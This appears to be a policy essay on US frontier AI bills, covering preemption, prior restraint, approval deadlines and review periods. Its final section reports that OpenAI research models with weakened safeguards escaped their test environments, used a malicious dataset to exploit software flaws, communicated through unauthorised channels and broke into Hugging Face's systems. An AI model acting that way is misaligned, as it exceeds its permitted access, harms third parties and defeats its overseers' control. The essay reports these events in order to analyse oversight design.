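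National rules are not necessarily weaker than state rules. The House bill requires faster incident reporting and sets larger fines than California's law. But it doesn't protect whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to reveal a hidden test. A ban on state action would also prevent states from correcting a federal mistake, and Congress legislates slowly.

Trahan changed her position on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her new summary would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". She had not yet published the bill's text. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are weaker, possibly clause by clause. California's law, for instance, has slower incident reporting but protects whistleblowers.

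Anthropic's position on state AI regulation has become harder to defend. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would make the government ask a judge before every suspension, and is consistent with the June position only if such a law counts as strong.

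Smaller companies would benefit from the thresholds in the House bill. A newcomer that had spent billions on training but earned no more than $50 million would need neither a safety framework nor a verifier, however dangerous its model. It would still have to publish a transparency report, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it. Testing organisations would also benefit, because the law would guarantee them customers. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo thinks disclosure and outside auditing could advance quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them.

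### Whether releasing a model is speech

A law that makes developers wait for permission could conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set the conditions for such a system. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but a court still convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the procedure gave films too little protection. Under the ruling, a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, specified time, and must prove to the court that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

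If releasing a model counts as speech in the same way, the case would affect the plans very differently. Anthropic's draft comes closest to satisfying it, because the government must sue and carry the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act also puts that burden on the Secretary at the hearing, but the developer has to file the lawsuit and may have to wait weeks before it can. Jayapal's approval requirement would probably fail without a deadline and a quick route to a judge. Warner's 21-day period is short and ends automatically, although a court could still ask why a speaker should have to wait at all.

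Supporters of the speech argument can point to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the code was expression and that the licensing system lacked the safeguards in *Freedman*. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech.

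A developer that publishes a model's weights has a similar argument, since researchers study weights and build on them. Developers also decide how their models should answer moral and political questions, which resembles an editor's choices. If officials could hold back a model until they liked its answers, they would have much of the power the First Amendment is meant to deny them.

The government can counter that it regulates what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function. Weights have an even weaker claim to be expression than source code, since no person can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge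 in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The Supreme Court has also limited *Freedman*, holding in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a city need not follow the full procedure when it issues permits for park events without regard to what people will say there. A test of whether an AI agent can break into a computer network seems similarly unrelated to opinion. A test of whether a chatbot explains how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because the reviewer has to read what the model writes.

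The government therefore has the better argument when the model is hosted and the review is limited to dangerous abilities. The case is closer when the weights are published, and no Supreme Court decision settles either question.

A model report is plainly speech, but these plans would force developers to publish one, not stop them from doing so, and courts usually allow the government to require factual statements about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could more easily resist having to explain why it considers a risk acceptable than having to report that a cyber test failed.

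### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November changed who will write the next version of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

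President Trump can still veto a bill. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down and so far prefers voluntary promises such as the White House Accord. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, a bill normally needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. A law on frontier AI will require some Republican support, which makes Jayapal's plan the least likely of the five to pass soon.

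The bipartisan efforts are in trouble, however. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

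Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It would not require review before release. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill.

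Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is already drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. The new House will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He wants federal safety standards that independent organisations verify, with fines for developers that violate them.

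## Which rule fits which document

Congress could set different rules for the different things a frontier developer files. A safety framework, a model report and an update to a model already on sale carry different risks, and delaying each has different drawbacks. The nine cases show which rules legislators could borrow for each.

| Case | Silence by the reviewer | Clock | If the evidence is inconclusive | Who may object or appeal |
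|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | No legal effect | Up to 30 days | The developer decides | Nobody, under the order |
| EU and three US states | No legal effect | Report due by release, or up to 15 business days later in the EU | The release goes ahead | Developers can go to court; outsiders cannot delay a release |
| China | The service stays offline | No deadline in the Interim Measures | The provider must satisfy officials | No clear appeal |
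| US share offerings | The offering may proceed, unless the company has waived the deadline | 20 days | The offering proceeds | The company can appeal against an order |
| New US chemicals | Permission before 2016, a longer wait since | 90 days, plus up to 90 | The EPA must restrict the chemical | The company can sue for a decision; outsiders can comment |
| US drugs | A trial may start; a sale may not | 30 days for a trial, usually 6 or 10 months after filing checks for a new drug | The FDA may say no | The company gets a hearing, then a court |
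| US mergers | The deal may close, without approval | 30 days, and usually 30 more after a document request | The government loses in court | States and injured parties can sue |
| Insurance and electricity rates | The new rate takes effect | 60 or 180 days for insurance, 60 for electricity | The company should lose, if anyone decides | Outsiders can oppose the rate and appeal |
| Bills in Congress | From no effect to an indefinite wait | 21 days in Warner's July bill; unclear or none in most others | Varies by bill | Mostly the developer |

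If the regulator doesn't respond, a product stays off the market in China, under the current chemicals law and in drug sales. Jayapal's outline would apply the same rule to frontier models. In most other cases, the applicant may go ahead. The split roughly follows whether money could repair the harm from a mistake. Investors can sue for their losses and electricity customers can get refunds, but money can't undo an injury from a drug. China doesn't fit this pattern, since its officials mostly look for forbidden content, and the old chemicals law didn't fit it either.

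In the regimes with firm deadlines, share issuers, chemical makers, merging companies and insurers all agree to extend the deadlines that the law guarantees them, because the reviewer could otherwise take action that is worse for them than the delay. The statutory period is therefore a poor guide to the actual wait, and an AI law would need to limit both extensions made by consent and those the reviewer imposes.

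The party that needs a decision usually has to persuade the one making it, as a drug company must persuade the FDA or the government must persuade a judge in a merger case. Outsiders have strong rights only in the rate cases, where they could lose money, and much weaker rights over chemicals and AI models, which can injure people who never bought them.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of silence

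Suppose the review period ends and the reviewer hasn't decided. A simple calculation shows when deemed approval costs less than prior approval.

Let p be the chance that such a filing hides a serious fault, and H the expected harm if it does. Deemed approval then has an expected cost of p × H. Let D be the social cost of a day's delay and w the number of extra days. If the filing is sound, which has a chance of 1 − p, waiting costs D × w for nothing. Deemed approval costs less when

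p × H < (1 − p) × D × w

This assumes that the reviewer finds every fault in the extra time, and that society loses nothing when a faulty model is late.

The following figures are invented. If p is 2%, D is $20 million a day and w is 60 days, the wait costs $1.2 billion for a sound model. Multiplying that cost by 98% and dividing by 2% gives a break-even H of $58.8 billion. Deemed approval is cheaper if the expected harm from a faulty model is below that figure. If p is 10% instead, the break-even falls to $10.8 billion.

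The $1 billion damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, offers a yardstick for H. With H at exactly $1 billion, a 60-day wait would be worth its cost only if p were above about 55%. With H at $100 billion, a p of 1.2% would be enough. A harm can therefore be catastrophic in law and still too small to justify a long wait for every undecided filing. (The comparison also requires someone to put a price on deaths.)

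Changing the length of the wait has just as large an effect:

| Extra wait | Break-even H if p = 2% | Break-even H if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $9.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 60 days | $58.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 480 days | $470.4 billion | $86.4 billion |

The last row is close to the 16-month average wait implied by the EPA's backlog of new chemicals. Prior approval is a reasonable precaution against many dangers if the office needs ten more days, but with a backlog like the EPA's it makes sense only against an enormous danger. A legislature that wants prior approval should therefore pay for the reviewers first.

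The money need not come from taxes. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body for frontier safety, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body might hire experts faster than a government office, but the companies would help choose the people who judge their own models and their rivals'.

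### Why undecided filings are riskier

The value of p should be the chance of a fault among filings that are still undecided, which is probably higher than among all filings. For example, if two of 100 filings contain a serious fault, reviewers might settle the 90 easiest in time and catch one of the faults. The other would be among the remaining ten, so the fault rate would be 2% for all filings but 10% for the undecided ones. A developer with an awkward result also has a reason to file it late or bury it in an annex, which makes the filing slower to review.

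However, p depends on the reason for the delay. If the office shuts for six weeks, as the SEC largely did in 2025, the undecided filings are a fairly ordinary sample and p stays near the average. It could even be lower if reviewers start with the most worrying filings and run out of time for the rest. A regulator could measure p by finishing the review of every model released by default and publishing how many had serious faults.

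The formula also leaves out some things that could change the answer.

Under this calculation, a 2% chance of losing $58.8 billion is no worse than a certain loss of about $1.2 billion. Many people would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, especially if the loss includes lives. Waiting also keeps both choices open, which matters most for published weights. H is smaller for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw it.

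Applicants and reviewers also adapt to the rule. Deemed approval rewards a developer for making its filing hard to read, which can raise p. Prior approval removes the reviewer's penalty for being late, so it can raise w.

Finally, reviewers miss some faults. If the extra 60 days would reveal only half of them, prior approval prevents only half the harm and the break-even H roughly doubles, to about $118 billion when p is 2%. The studies of drug-review deadlines suggest that hurried reviewers miss more faults, but they don't give a rate usable for AI.

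### Thirty, 45 or 90 days

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score of what language models can do. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

The release dates published by Epoch AI can be used to test different review periods against the 16 of those leads that have ended. In the same data, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough measure of how far behind the frontier a delay would leave the public.

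| Review period | Leads that were shorter | Growth in the top score during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 of 16 | 1.2 points |
| 45 days | 7 of 16 | 1.7 points |
| 90 days | 14 of 16 | 3.5 points |

If only one developer had had to wait 90 days, it would nearly always have launched a model that a rival had already overtaken. If every developer had to wait 90 days, all releases would move back equally and each lead would last as long as before. The danger to competition therefore comes mostly from uneven waits, for example when one company's waiting period is paused for a month and its rival's isn't. A uniform delay would instead harm the public. A 90-day wait would leave users behind by almost the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 3.9 points more.

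The seven-week figure exaggerates how quickly companies lose their lead. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error. Half of the 16 leads ended because OpenAI replaced its own model, so OpenAI stayed in the lead. A lead is also worth more to the developer than to society, because customers who cannot get the best model can use one that is almost as good. This is a reason to set D well below the developer's lost sales.

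Thirty days looks workable for an ordinary release if testing starts promptly. SecureBio needed 18 days to report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cyber tests could run at the same time. But Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that partner access can add to the wait. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 12 days, so a preview of that length after a full 30-day review would bring the total to 42 days. A law should specify whether partners get the model during the review period or only after it.

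A 45-day review period allows time for one more round of tests but is close to the median lead. A 90-day period is too long for a finished model and is acceptable only if most of it falls during training.

Foreign competition also limits how long a waiting period can be. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, came out on 16 July 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score at least as high on Epoch AI's index. By that measure, even a 90-day wait would have ended before a downloadable model caught up. But the index measures general ability, and a foreign model could catch up sooner in hacking or biology.

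### Rules for four filings

The cost comparison favours different rules for different documents, mainly because D varies so much between them.

| Filing | During the review | Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety framework | The old version stays in force | Prior approval | 90 days to decide |
| Routine model report | The model waits | Deemed approval | 30 days |
| Minor update | The update goes out | Notice-only filing | None |
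| Model at the highest risk level | Testers and selected partners use it | Prior approval | 45 days to decide |

Under both prior-approval rules, a reviewer's delay would not count as permission, but the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

The strictest rule suits a **yearly safety framework**, even though existing laws only require developers to publish or file one. A developer can keep releasing models under last year's framework while officials read the new one, so delay costs very little. With invented figures of $100,000 a day, a 180-day delay and a p of 10%, the break-even H is only $162 million. A weak framework could also lead to mistakes with every model the company makes that year.

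The reviewer would need criteria. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer can more easily prove that it has taken reasonable steps than that a model is safe. A new developer has no earlier framework to fall back on, so the regulator should publish a basic one that any company can adopt immediately.

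The main reason to doubt prior approval for frameworks is that nobody knows how strict a framework should be. If officials approve a threshold that is too lax, the error applies across the whole company, which can later point to the official approval. Officials might also delay an improvement, though the law could prevent this by letting stricter safeguards take effect immediately. Making approvals expire yearly limits the harm from a lax threshold but doesn't prevent it.

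A **routine model report** covers a model that independent tests place below the highest risk level and that the developer will host. The product can't be released while officials read the report, so D is high, but the developer can withdraw the model later if the officials missed something. A thirty-day review with deemed approval suits these conditions. The reviewer could object because an important test is missing, without having to prove that the model would fail it.

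Critics could fairly say that this treats neglect as permission, especially if the office is short of staff. The statute could borrow from merger law and provide that a deemed approval never prevents a later order to withdraw the model. The developer could then launch the model but might have to withdraw it if new evidence emerged. That would make the approval less valuable to business customers, who want to know that the model will still be available next year.

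A developer that wants to publish a model's weights shouldn't get this treatment, because an order issued after publication would come too late. It would have to file under the rule for the highest risk level, unless tests showed that the model added little to what people could already download.

For a **minor update**, filing a notice is enough if the law can distinguish minor changes from major ones. Developers change their models often, and a 30-day wait for each change would mostly delay repairs. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is a good start. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning or adding a feature, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

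The weakness is that developers would classify their own changes, and small changes can add up. A short description of the change between SecureBio's two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra might not have revealed how differently they would behave. The reviewer should therefore compare each update with the last version officials examined, rather than with the previous update, and be able to demand a full report. Warner's July bill would set up a public registry of frontier models, which could also list these updates.

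Prior approval is the natural choice for a model at the highest risk level, one that could give real help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, because H may be far above any of the break-even figures for a 60-day wait. The developer should get written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal. Outside testers could work with the model during the review, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment already excludes access given mainly for evaluation. Selected hospitals, banks and power companies could also use it during the review to repair their own systems, which would lower D.

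This exception could soon become the main rule. OpenAI judged both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, so the strictest review would already cover the company's leading products. If every later flagship reaches the same level, the 30-day rule will apply only to older or smaller models, and officials will have the power over the whole industry that opponents of licensing fear. A law could raise the threshold as defences improve, but officials would have to be willing to give up some of their power. The law must also set its own definition of "Critical", because a developer judged on its own scale could avoid review by rating its model lower.

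### One filing, day by day

The hypothetical timetable below applies the 30-day rule to a routine model report that lacks an important cyber test. The 30 days are calendar days, and the reviewer can pause the count once.

| Date in 2027 | Day on the clock | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 | The developer files the report |
| 5 March | 5 | Last day for the reviewer to name missing documents; it names none |
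| 10 March | 10 | Outside objections close; an expert working for a hospital group points out the missing test |
| 15 March | 15 | The reviewer agrees, objects in writing and stops the clock |
| 22 March | 16 | The developer sends the test results and the clock restarts |
| 2 April | 27 | The reviewer refuses, because the safeguards failed the test |
| 5 April | 30 | The period would have ended |
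| 9 April | – | Last day for the developer to appeal |
| 23 April | – | Last day for the court to rule |

Without an objection, the developer could have released the model on 31 March. If the reviewer had made no decision after the new results arrived, the release date would have been 6 April. The hospital group would then have had a week to challenge the deemed approval, using the written record of its objection, and could have asked the judge to suspend the model.

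After a refusal, the developer can also fix the safeguards and file again. The reviewer should then have ten days, rather than another 30, to check the changed part and repeat a sample of the other tests. If the developer appeals instead, the court checks whether the refusal is based on a specific failure and on evidence in the file. Doubt about the safeguards counts against the developer, who is best placed to run another test.

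The contested case takes 53 days from filing to ruling, slightly longer than the median lead. Most developers would probably fix the model rather than appeal, even if they thought the reviewer was wrong. The right of appeal would still affect how officials write their refusals, because some company will eventually use it.

Two weeks is very little time for a judge to understand a dispute about hacking tests, and a hurried judge may defer to the reviewer. Allowing only one stop is also a problem, because an official who still has doubts on day 30 must either refuse the release or allow it, and refusing is usually safer for the official's career. A second stop with the developer's consent would ease this, but developers would feel obliged to consent, as companies selling shares do.

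### Harm before any release

This timetable would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened during internal testing at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. They then gained wider access rights and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

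Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

At first OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. In a fuller account in August, it attributed the incident mainly to a research model for internal use only. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet.

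A review tied to release would have missed this for at least two reasons. OpenAI never had to file a report on the research model, because it wasn't offering that model to anyone. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release on 9 July, but officials deciding on a release mainly need to know how a model behaves with the safeguards customers will get, and OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for the test.

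Some groups therefore want review to start earlier. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for more examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally". The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this request. It would require a developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and Crowell & Moring note that the Secretary's emergency orders could suspend development and internal use as well as deployment. But the Secretary could act only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft is narrower still, since only a judge could halt a model. The draft's ban on action by agencies other than the Commerce Department also covers internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its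 own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Prior approval of all internal use would be hard to run. Developers have to use a model to find out what it can do, so if a reviewer required test results before approving any use, they would have no permitted way to produce them. Developers also make many experimental versions that they soon discard, most of them harmless. If officials could hold these up, they could slow a company's research as well as its sales, with even less evidence to justify the delay. Prior approval would also give more people early knowledge of the most valuable models, which increases the risk of theft.

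Drug law is a partial precedent, because the FDA reviews the plan for a first trial before anyone knows whether the drug works. An AI reviewer could likewise examine the test environment before the model, checking which networks the agents can reach, who watches them and who can stop them. The yearly framework could include the developer's containment methods, so that the reviewer would approve them once instead of approving every experiment. The developer would then give, say, five working days' notice before running a highly capable new model with reduced safeguards and hacking tools. The reviewer could object during that time if the planned test departed from the approved methods.

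A company with a good containment plan may still carry it out badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own technical report, which found that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An official who had read only the containment plan would have known less than OpenAI's staff did.

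A 72-hour reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, applied to every escape from a test environment, would have been more useful here. Officials would have learned of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if someone at OpenAI had recognised the escapes for what they were. The reviewer would also need the power to suspend that kind of test until the developer had repaired the environment. Such an order would interrupt one line of research for days or weeks and leave the company's products on sale, so even a mistaken order would do much less harm than mistakenly blocking a model's release.
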